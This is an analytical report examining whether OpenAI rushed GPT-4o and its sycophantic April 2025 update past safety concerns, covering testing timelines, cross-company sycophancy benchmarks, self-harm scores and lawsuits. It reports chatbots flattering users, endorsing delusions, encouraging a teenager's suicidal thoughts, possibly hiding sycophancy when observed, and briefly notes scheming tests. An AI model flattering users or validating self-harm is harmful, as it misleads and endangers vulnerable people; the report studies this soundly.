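Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update alongside two other OpenAI decisions from the same month. On 14 April OpenAI launched another model, GPT-4.1, before publishing its safety report. On 15 April it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that no longer listed "mass manipulation" among the risks to assess before release. Both decisions are consistent with OpenAI rushing, but the late safety report is stronger evidence. A test for mass manipulation would presumably have looked for things like propaganda, and might well have missed excessive praise for one user's business plan.

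The most damaging admission is that OpenAI gave user approval more weight than its testers' doubts. It said it had considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided not to, so the people who approved the launch knew about the doubts. This is strong evidence that a product measure outranked expert judgement, but weaker evidence of commercial pressure, because managers who simply trust numbers more than hunches would have made the same decision without a deadline.

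OpenAI's statement that the launch was "the wrong call" gets the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence that product pressure overrode safety. The company had already withdrawn the update, and users had spent a weekend mocking it. A careful company would say the same after an honest mistake, though a careless one might also say it to end the criticism.

### The case for an override

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to test for one of the most likely faults, though a test would not have been hard to build, and then "ignored their internal experts who noticed and raised the alarm". The essay calls the process "close to a five alarm fire".

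"Raised the alarm" is stronger than anything OpenAI has admitted, but the argument doesn't depend on how forcefully the testers objected. When they reported that something felt wrong, they were giving the kind of feedback OpenAI had asked for. If such an objection can't stop a launch without quantitative evidence, the testers have little power over the problems that metrics miss, which hands-on testing was meant to catch.

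OpenAI also had earlier warnings about emotional reliance on chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace them to 2020, when many users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who was then working on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance to vulnerable people. She told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

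In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. But it was a reason to be wary of treating frequent visits as a sign of success.

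In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some of his deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the messages "got it on our radar". All this makes it hard to believe that the risk took the whole company by surprise. It is much less clear whether anyone connected that risk with the testers' unease about this particular update.

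### The case for a failure of measurement

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more worried about tone, and the safety tests it used at the time did not detect a problem. The people who approved the update were therefore weighing good test scores and happy trial users against a vague sense of unease. They chose badly, but they could have made that choice even if they cared about safety.

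OpenAI also wrote that it didn't properly announce the update because it had expected it to be "fairly subtle". If that is true, the company had less reason to force the update past an objection, because a minor change in personality could easily have waited a week. But Altman's post on X about improved intelligence and personality suggests somewhat more excitement than "subtle" implies.

The quick rollback is also weak evidence against the claim that product pressure overrode safety. OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though trial users had preferred it, and a company that cared only about usage might have kept it longer. But public ridicule had by then made the update a commercial liability, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to withdraw it.

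The measurement explanation fits OpenAI's account of the testing better, while the override explanation fits what employees told the Times about over-the-top validation. But a failure of measurement can itself result from product pressure. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot by the hour, day, week and month. More than two years later, OpenAI still had no release test for flattery. It had put much less money and effort into checking whether the chatbot was honest with people than into tracking whether they came back. This is good evidence for the pressure claim, but it doesn't establish the override claim, because a company can neglect to measure a problem without anyone deciding to ignore it.

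### What the silence about deadlines is worth

Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a deadline, a rival or a revenue target, but this omission is only weak evidence that the company didn't rush. Suppose a company that rushed out an update to beat a rival would admit it in a public post one time in twenty, and a company that hadn't rushed would never make such an admission. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers the probability that the company rushed from 50 percent to just under 49 percent.

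OpenAI chose what to put in its blog post, so readers can't infer from the lack of any mention of a deadline either that there was none or that the company was concealing one. The omission would be stronger evidence if someone had asked OpenAI's managers about a deadline under oath, or if the company had published the messages in which they approved the launch.

Some evidence of competitive pressure comes from outside the posts. In DT Next's reprint, Adler recalls that after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines earlier in 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and promised to bring some releases forward. Adler contrasts this with OpenAI's charter, which had warned against a race that left no time for safety precautions. Altman's promise supports the pressure claim because it directly concerns launch dates. But he was speaking generally and didn't link the April update to DeepSeek or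 to any particular date.

### Adler's criticism

Adler once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, so he knows what the company could have checked. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as calling it "concerning" that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. By October he had gone further, writing that OpenAI had a record of ignoring well-known risks, although he still believed it wanted its products to be safe.

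Yet Adler also offered the best argument for seeing the episode as a technical failure. He told Goldman that nobody could fully solve such problems yet, because they are a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable. A developer who tries to train sycophancy out might only teach the model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), posted on 8 May 2025, Adler wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", then asked what those tests would have shown. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage".

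These positions are compatible, because OpenAI could have been unable to fix sycophancy and still at fault for not checking how bad it was. Adler had left the company before the update, so his criticism adds expert judgement about what OpenAI should have done, but no new facts about why it went ahead with the update.

OpenAI came closest to replying in its post of 2 May, the day after Goldman's article was published. It conceded Adler's point about testing and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In August, OpenAI (2025) wrote that reducing sycophancy was already "a major effort" and that it had made substantial progress with its new model, GPT-5. Neither statement addresses the charge that the company had ignored a risk it knew about.

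### Were other companies' models less sycophantic?

If companies with a stronger reputation for safety also make sycophantic models, then sycophancy is about as likely from a careful company as from a careless one, a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic is the obvious comparison because it markets itself on safety.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested for sycophancy and found it to some degree in every model except OpenAI's o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's tests covered other issues, such as hallucination and resistance to manipulation by users.

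*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a third-party summary, describes how Anthropic used AI agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. In one part, an agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Some models, most often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, pushed back on simulated users' delusions at first but later endorsed them.

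Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4 is also a statement against interest, which makes it more believable. Anthropic had had a sycophancy test since 2022, so the finding suggests that such a test is not enough to keep sycophancy out of a finished model. But the scenarios were artificial, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score them, and OpenAI cautioned that the exercise did not allow exact comparisons. The tests also came after the rollback, so they can't show whether the April update was worse than anything Anthropic had released.

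Other tests from 2025 and 2026 rank the companies differently. In The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the researcher Sam Paech had a chatbot play a suggestible user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 did best with 87 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored below ChatGPT-4o, which surprised even an OpenAI researcher.

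*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examined how models respond to delusional beliefs as a conversation grows longer. It used one simulated user, "Lee", who comes to believe that the world is a simulation. According to PC Gamer's *Grok 4.1 instructed the user to drive an iron nail*, GPT-4o was in the high-risk group with models from Google and xAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 Instant were low-risk. One simulated user is a narrow basis for ranking companies, but OpenAI notably had a model in each group.

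In a much broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They sent each model two opening messages per decision, one leaning each way, and had a Claude model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. OpenAI's models did somewhat worse than most, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, averaged together, more sycophantic than 73.5 percent of the others. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

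Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people also bears on motive. When they instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. If extra flattery doesn't attract customers, a company has little commercial reason to supply it. But the participants were making decisions set by the experiment, while ChatGPT's users often talk about their own lives. OpenAI's motive also depends on what its managers believed in April 2025, when their own trial had indicated that users liked the new version.

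The most demanding recent test is Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. A simulated user pressed each of eight current models for agreement over five exchanges, in 390 scenarios. xAI's Grok 4.6 gave way or flattered the user least often, in 26.2 percent of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 27.4 percent. The researchers favoured scenarios in which another model had already failed, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

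Together, the comparisons make sycophancy itself weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities. But finding it in Anthropic's or Google's models doesn't show that OpenAI resisted commercial pressure, because those companies also compete for users and may tolerate flattery for the same reason. The comparisons also measure only how models behave, so they can't show whether another company would have released the April update despite its testers' doubts.

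Pulipaka and colleagues also found that developers have some control over the problem, even though no established training method removes it. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its failure rate from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the same instruction made Gemini mishandle the user's feelings, for instance by ignoring them, in 41.8 percent of cases, up from 5.5 percent. An instruction that asked for both honesty and warmth lowered sycophancy to 24.9 percent without making the model colder. A company that wants a friendly chatbot therefore has a legitimate reason to accept some risk of flattery, but it still has to decide how much.

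## Was GPT-4o's safety testing cut short before its May 2024 launch?

OpenAI cut short part of GPT-4o's safety testing, running one set of tests in a single week to keep a launch date that its leaders had already set. A member of the team responsible admitted that this was "not the best way to do it". But those tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons, so more time on them would almost certainly not have revealed the behaviour that the lawsuits describe. GPT-4o got a perfect score on OpenAI's separate self-harm test because the test was too easy.

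### Where the one-week claim comes from

The claim that testing was cut short comes from a July 2024 Washington Post article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, told the Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing procedure to meet the May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three objected that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also reported that employees complained about the compressed schedule, and that many expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated the procedure as an afterthought.

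The Post did not explain why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI timed its live demonstration of GPT-4o to "steal the thunder" from Google, which was due to present new features for its Gemini chatbot later that week.

In the same Post article, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took place within one week. He said that this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and had spoken to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as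 soon as the final model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new body that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to study them. The representative recalled, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that it had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that its teams had found the launch stressful. Held added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time for the process in future.

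The two sides agree that the final tests took a week and that the schedule was tight. They differ mainly over whether a week was enough. The representative had good reason to defend the team's work, so his admission is better evidence than the anonymous criticism, and it makes the claim of pressure very probable for this launch.

The party is weak evidence, because under the fallback plan OpenAI would have had some version of GPT-4o to celebrate whatever the tests showed. The plan itself is more informative. It was a real precaution, since it gave the company a way to avoid shipping a version that had failed, but it also protected the launch date. Days after the launch, Brockman and Altman wrote that it was fine if OpenAI's safety bar delayed releases, yet the company's leaders had planned the GPT-4o launch so that a bad result need not delay it.

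It is harder to judge whether this amounts to an override. Employees objected, leaders knew by April that time was short, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the date. But the reported objections were to the schedule, not to a danger found in the model, and OpenAI did run the tests. The weakest point in its defence is the short time it gave the Safety Advisory Group, which may have been too little to understand the results even if the tests themselves could be finished in a week.

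### What the week's tests looked for

Many retellings omit that the one-week tests were for catastrophic risks. The Washington Examiner's headline, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, suggests that all of GPT-4o's safety testing took a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* has a similar headline, but its text mentions the tests' purpose. Lawsuits have also expanded the claim. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into that week, but the Post did not report that OpenAI had planned months of testing.

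The compressed tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. OpenAI described the tests in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. They covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. If a model passed the threshold for high risk in any category, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk to medium.

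OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 tasks from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, the model completed 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. Experts and novices also answered questions relevant to creating a biological threat, some with help from GPT-4o and others with only the internet. GPT-4o never succeeded in 100 trials of tasks such as setting up a copy of a language model on a rented server. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of low risk in every category except persuasion, where it judged the model borderline medium.

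Persuasion is the category closest to the subject of the lawsuits, but the two are still very different. OpenAI measured whether articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. Overall, they were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The plaintiffs mostly describe a chatbot that went along with what a user already believed or felt. A model that agreed with everyone would change very few opinions, so it would look harmless on this test.

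The Preparedness testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout its development, "including a final sweep before model launch". That fits the representative's statement that the team had already tested an earlier version, so the week was probably the time allowed for testing the final version. OpenAI published this account after the Post's article had embarrassed it, so it had good reason to emphasise the earlier work.

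### What else OpenAI tested, and when

OpenAI also used red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries took part between early March and late June 2024. Ten people began with single exchanges on early versions of the model. Later groups of 30 and then 65 also held longer conversations. In the last phase, 65 people tried the voice feature in ChatGPT's iPhone app. The testers' topics included self-harm, the model's perception of emotions, and anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as a person.

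Outside testers therefore started work more than two months before the launch and continued for about six weeks after the public got the text version. OpenAI didn't date the individual phases, so the card doesn't show how many of the longer conversations took place before 13 May. Much of the work concerned speech, which OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released. For text and images, OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version.

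Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o only after the text launch. METR gave the model 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured. Apollo tested whether the model could scheme against the people overseeing it, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both results were reassuring, but alarming results would have come too late to delay the text launch.

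The delay to the voice feature is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Speech was the most striking part of the May demonstration, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had postponed it until autumn because safety tests were continuing. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to unfinished engineering, but a company that always put launches first would have been less likely to hold back its main attraction.

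OpenAI also wrote about emotional reliance. During early testing, it had noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these instances appeared benign but that it needed to study how the effects might develop over longer periods. It warned that people might come to need less human contact, which could comfort lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers details about its users creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

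This passage appears in a discussion of GPT-4o's possible effects on society. OpenAI gave no score for emotional reliance and set no threshold that could stop a release. None of the card's scored tests measured sycophancy. By August 2024, OpenAI had outlined one of the dangers that plaintiffs would later blame for deaths, and had promised only to study it further. The company followed up with the MIT research that autumn. But the lack of a test for a risk OpenAI had noticed is more relevant to the lawsuits than the week it spent testing for bioweapons and hacking risks.

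### Would more time have helped?

A safety test can miss a fault because it doesn't look for it, or because it looks and fails to find it in the time available:

chance of catching a fault = chance that a test covers it × chance that this test finds it in time

More time would have made the Preparedness tests more thorough, but it would not have changed what they tested for. They barely covered self-harm, emotional reliance and sycophancy, so extra weeks would have made almost no difference to whether they found those problems.

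A later launch might have helped indirectly. If OpenAI had waited until the end of June, it would have finished all the red teaming before the release, and staff would have had six more weeks to notice problems in ordinary use. This is the best argument that the rush mattered to ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI reported no self-harm problem in the text model even after the red teaming ended. A tester's session is also very different from months of confiding in a chatbot. Adam Raine eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT, according to his parents' complaint.

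OpenAI also didn't yet have the right tests to run, even if it had allowed more time. When it published safety results for an October 2025 version of GPT-5, OpenAI noted that its tests for emotional reliance and mental health had not been available when it launched the August version, 15 months after GPT-4o. When OpenAI later ran those tests on the August version, only 50.7 percent of its replies were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27.3 percent on mental health, compared with 97.6 and 92.6 percent for the October version.

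### 100 percent or 73.5 percent?

The Raines have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI used for self-harm. They cite the system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, and allege that GPT-4o scored 100 percent for "identifying" self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. Both numbers also appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which the company published two days earlier for a pair of models that anyone can download. The card gives results for four models:

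| Model | Older test: self-harm intent and instructions combined | Newer test: self-harm intent | Newer test: self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

In both tests, another AI model grades the replies, and the score is the share it does not flag as unsafe under OpenAI's policies. So in the newer test, the grader flagged 26.5 percent of GPT-4o's replies in the instructions category as unsafe. The scores do not measure whether a model can identify anything.

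The 100 and 73.5 percent scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ in several ways. The older test combines two categories that the newer one separates. OpenAI describes the newer test's conversations as closer to real use, "highly multi-turn" and less straightforward, and says it deliberately made the set harder and expects lower scores. Longer conversations and harder requests may each account for some of the 26.5-point drop, but the published figures don't show how much.

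GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later, both scored 100 percent on the older test, but on the newer one GPT-4o gave unsafe replies in the instructions category more than two and a half times as often as o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledged that its recent models "saturate" the older test, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for it to measure improvement. GPT-4o had already reached the maximum by August 2024, when OpenAI published a self-harm score of 1.0 for the text version then in ChatGPT.

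The 73.5 percent figure may not reflect how GPT-4o behaved at its May 2024 launch. OpenAI had updated the model several times before the newer test, and the results table labels it only as "GPT-4o". OpenAI also warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT gave dangerous answers in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm.

Even so, it suggests how little time a better test would have needed. If the launch version had failed at the same rate, and each conversation were an independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply in ten test conversations would have been

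1 − 0.735^10 ≈ 0.95

OpenAI could have held ten conversations in an afternoon, so a week was plenty of time to find this fault if anyone had been running a test like the newer one.

The Raines go further, alleging that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores". The first allegation overlooks the red team's longer conversations, which covered self-harm among many other subjects. But OpenAI published no score from those conversations, so nobody outside can tell how GPT-4o did in them. The second allegation is about intent, which the scores can't establish, because OpenAI would have published a perfect score whether it trusted an easy test or chose one to look good. OpenAI also later published the unflattering score itself.

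There is better evidence that the length of a conversation itself matters. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post quoted in the *First Amended Complaint* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. The Raines allow that OpenAI either discovered the weakness in the compressed testing and launched anyway, or learned of it in the following months. Only the first possibility would support the claim of an override at the May 2024 launch. OpenAI eventually added tests that simulate extended conversations about self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant.

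### Did OpenAI allow more time for later models?

After GPT-4o, Held promised more time for testing, but nine months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Chivers's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

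OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. Automation could reasonably explain some of the change, since a program can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks. It is less convincing as a reason to shorten the slow work of finding dangers that nobody has yet written a question about. GPT-4 was also a much bigger step beyond its predecessor than many later models were, so its six months of testing is a demanding standard for them.

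The Financial Times report strengthens the claim that safety testing was under pressure. Some of its eight sources may also have spoken to the Post, but they were describing later models, and they included testers from outside OpenAI. They also spoke before the April 2025 update, so the scandal over its flattery can't have influenced their accounts. City AM's quotation from Kokotajlo, who said the AI companies are "all in a rush", adds much less, because he was one of the people who gave the original warning.

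The reported complaints were again largely about catastrophic risks. One concerned fine-tuning, which here means training a model further to see what dangerous abilities it might reveal. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reported such a result for GPT-4o on one biological task, but none for its newer models. OpenAI did run this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b that summer, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. But OpenAI had a special reason to be careful with that model, because anyone can download and retrain it.

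A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development, instead of the version it releases. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be good enough for a bioweapons test, because a little more training is unlikely to teach a model much new biology. Relying on that similarity is riskier when testing how a model treats people, because an update can change that noticeably, as the April 2025 update did two weeks after the Financial Times published its report.

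## What do the lawsuits allege, and where does each allegation come from?

The people suing OpenAI allege that it rushed GPT-4o to market, designed it to keep users talking and weakened its rules on suicide, and that users died or fell ill as a result. Their best evidence is the users' chat logs, which record how ChatGPT behaved, and OpenAI's published rules. Most of their allegations about the launch come from newspaper reports and the departing researchers themselves, so these allegations can't independently confirm the researchers' warning. The most direct allegation of an override is that Altman personally overruled safety staff, but none of the three private complaints examined here cites a source for it.

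### Who is suing OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. In their first complaint, they accused the company of releasing GPT-4o without adequate testing. In October they amended it to allege that OpenAI had also twice deliberately removed protections for suicidal users. According to *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amendment, this changed the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

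In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concerned suicides, and three were for people who said ChatGPT had led them into delusions or breakdowns. Private suits from 2026 include *Carrier*, *Lines* and *Habib*. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, Kristie Carrier blames GPT-4o for the July 2025 death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. In *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o fed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged a suicide attempt that he survived in March 2025.

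On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", Fortune (2026) reported. The state alleges that OpenAI put speed to market and commercial growth ahead of users' safety, according to State AG Report.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it appear compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about its safety. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot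 is hurting children* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) describes the suits as part of a wider campaign that had already brought an $18 billion settlement from Meta over children's safety.

Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values. That demand is closer to Leike and Saunders's concerns than any of the allegations about flattery are. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", though no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. All eight coordinated their suits, so the filings are not independent investigations that reached the same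 conclusion.

### Where the Raines' allegations come from

The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best one to examine closely because later complaints contain many of the same allegations. In its opening paragraph, the Raines say they have personal knowledge of their own acts and experiences and allege everything else "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. That includes every allegation about what happened inside OpenAI, though readers can trace many of those to a source.

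| Allegation | Where it comes from | What the source is worth |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help | Chat logs on Adam's devices | Strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, though the Raines chose the extracts |
| OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025 | OpenAI's own documents | Anyone can check the wording, but the Raines' reading is open to dispute |
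| OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week | Press reports, chiefly the Washington Post's | As good as the Post's sources, who did not mention months of planned tests |
| Safety took a back seat to products | Statements by former staff, chiefly Leike | This is the warning itself, so it can't confirm the warning |
| The rushed launch set off the departures | Inference from the order of events | Weak, because Leike described a much longer disagreement |
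| OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts | Inference from the GPT-5 system card | Overlooks the longer conversations in the red teaming |
| OpenAI changed its self-harm rules to increase engagement | Inference from timing and from the product's design | The published rules give no such reason |
| OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024 | Information and belief, which the Raines state again for this allegation | Only OpenAI's records could confirm it |
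| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for tests | Information and belief, with no source named | Very important if true, but impossible to check so far |

The chat logs are the main new evidence that the Raines brought. The replies they quote are disturbing, and several treat Adam's wish to die as reasonable. The Raines also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but these totals are less informative, because a reply that named a suicide hotline would count the same as one that encouraged him.

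The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the company never stopped a conversation. They don't explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI offers a moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the logs through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its staff or systems noticed at the time. By the Raines' account, the last image Adam uploaded scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. That looks more like a failure to detect the risk than a warning someone ignored, though the earlier high-scoring messages are harder to excuse.

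Even the strongest of this evidence concerns only the harm claim. A chat log can show that ChatGPT wrote something terrible, but not who approved the model, what they knew or whether they rushed.

### The launch and the departures

To support their claim that OpenAI put products before safety, the Raines rely on other people's accounts. They attribute the one-week testing period to "reports". Their quotations about the launch party, the "squeezed" schedule, the "dismayed" employees and Saunders's remark about rushed work all match the Washington Post's July 2024 article. They quote Leike's thread to support the complaint that OpenAI gave safety research too little computing power. They also cite Helen Toner, a former board member who publicly accused Altman of withholding information from the board, but she was explaining why the board fired him in November 2023, six months before GPT-4o.

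These paragraphs therefore add no evidence for the warning beyond Leike's thread and the Post's article. The Raines' lawyers did nothing improper by using published material, since they had no access to OpenAI's internal files when they began.

The Raines also arrange this material in a way that makes it look more closely tied to GPT-4o than it was. They write that "after the rushed launch" Saunders revealed a pattern of hurried safety work. He spoke after the launch, but he had left OpenAI three months before it, so he was describing earlier products. They also allege that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers. But Leike wrote of a long disagreement about priorities and did not mention GPT-4o, and Sutskever praised the company's leaders when he left. The launch may have finally prompted one or both of them to leave, but the complaint doesn't quote either of them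 saying so.

The Raines include one answer from Altman, which he gave at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died. When an interviewer asked about the departures, Altman replied, "I would really point to our track record," and argued that OpenAI learns to make systems safe by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The Raines treat this as a dismissal of the researchers. It also fairly summarizes the company's long-standing case for gradual release, though the stakes were already high for a person in crisis using ChatGPT.

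### Did Altman overrule his safety staff?

The Raines allege in their complaint that when safety personnel demanded more time for red teaming, "Altman personally overruled them." If true, this would be strong evidence for the override claim about the May 2024 launch. The Raines also allege that Altman moved the launch forward after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May.

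The Raines name no document, witness or news report to support the alleged overruling. The sentence after this allegation quotes an anonymous employee's complaint about the launch party, which could give the impression that the same employee described Altman's decision. The closest thing in the Post's account is the fallback plan that Murati and other leaders agreed on with the preparedness team, which was a compromise over a tight schedule, not the refusal that the Raines describe.

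The Raines are also suing up to ten unnamed employees who, they allege, "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons". They state in the complaint that they don't yet know who those people are, which makes it less likely that they had a detailed inside account. They may still have had a confidential source for Altman's role. The complaint doesn't show whether they did or whether they reasoned that a chief executive must have made the final decision.

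Later plaintiffs repeat the allegation without supporting it. Carrier and Lines both footnote much of their account of the launch, but not this allegation. Florida's complaint, as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, includes almost the same sentence as the Raines', ending in "Altman personally overruled them". Appearing in four complaints doesn't make the allegation better established unless one of the plaintiffs has a separate source.

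### Events out of order

*Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* make a more basic mistake about the timing of the warning. Near its start, the *Carrier* complaint says safety researchers warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Altman promised to do more. It then says, "But OpenAI did not do what Altman promised," and alleges that Altman instead rushed GPT-4o to market. *Lines* presents these events in the same order.

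It can't have happened in that order. GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, Leike posted his thread on 17 May, and Altman had not yet made the promise at the time of the launch. Both complaints later give the correct order, with Leike leaving after the launch.

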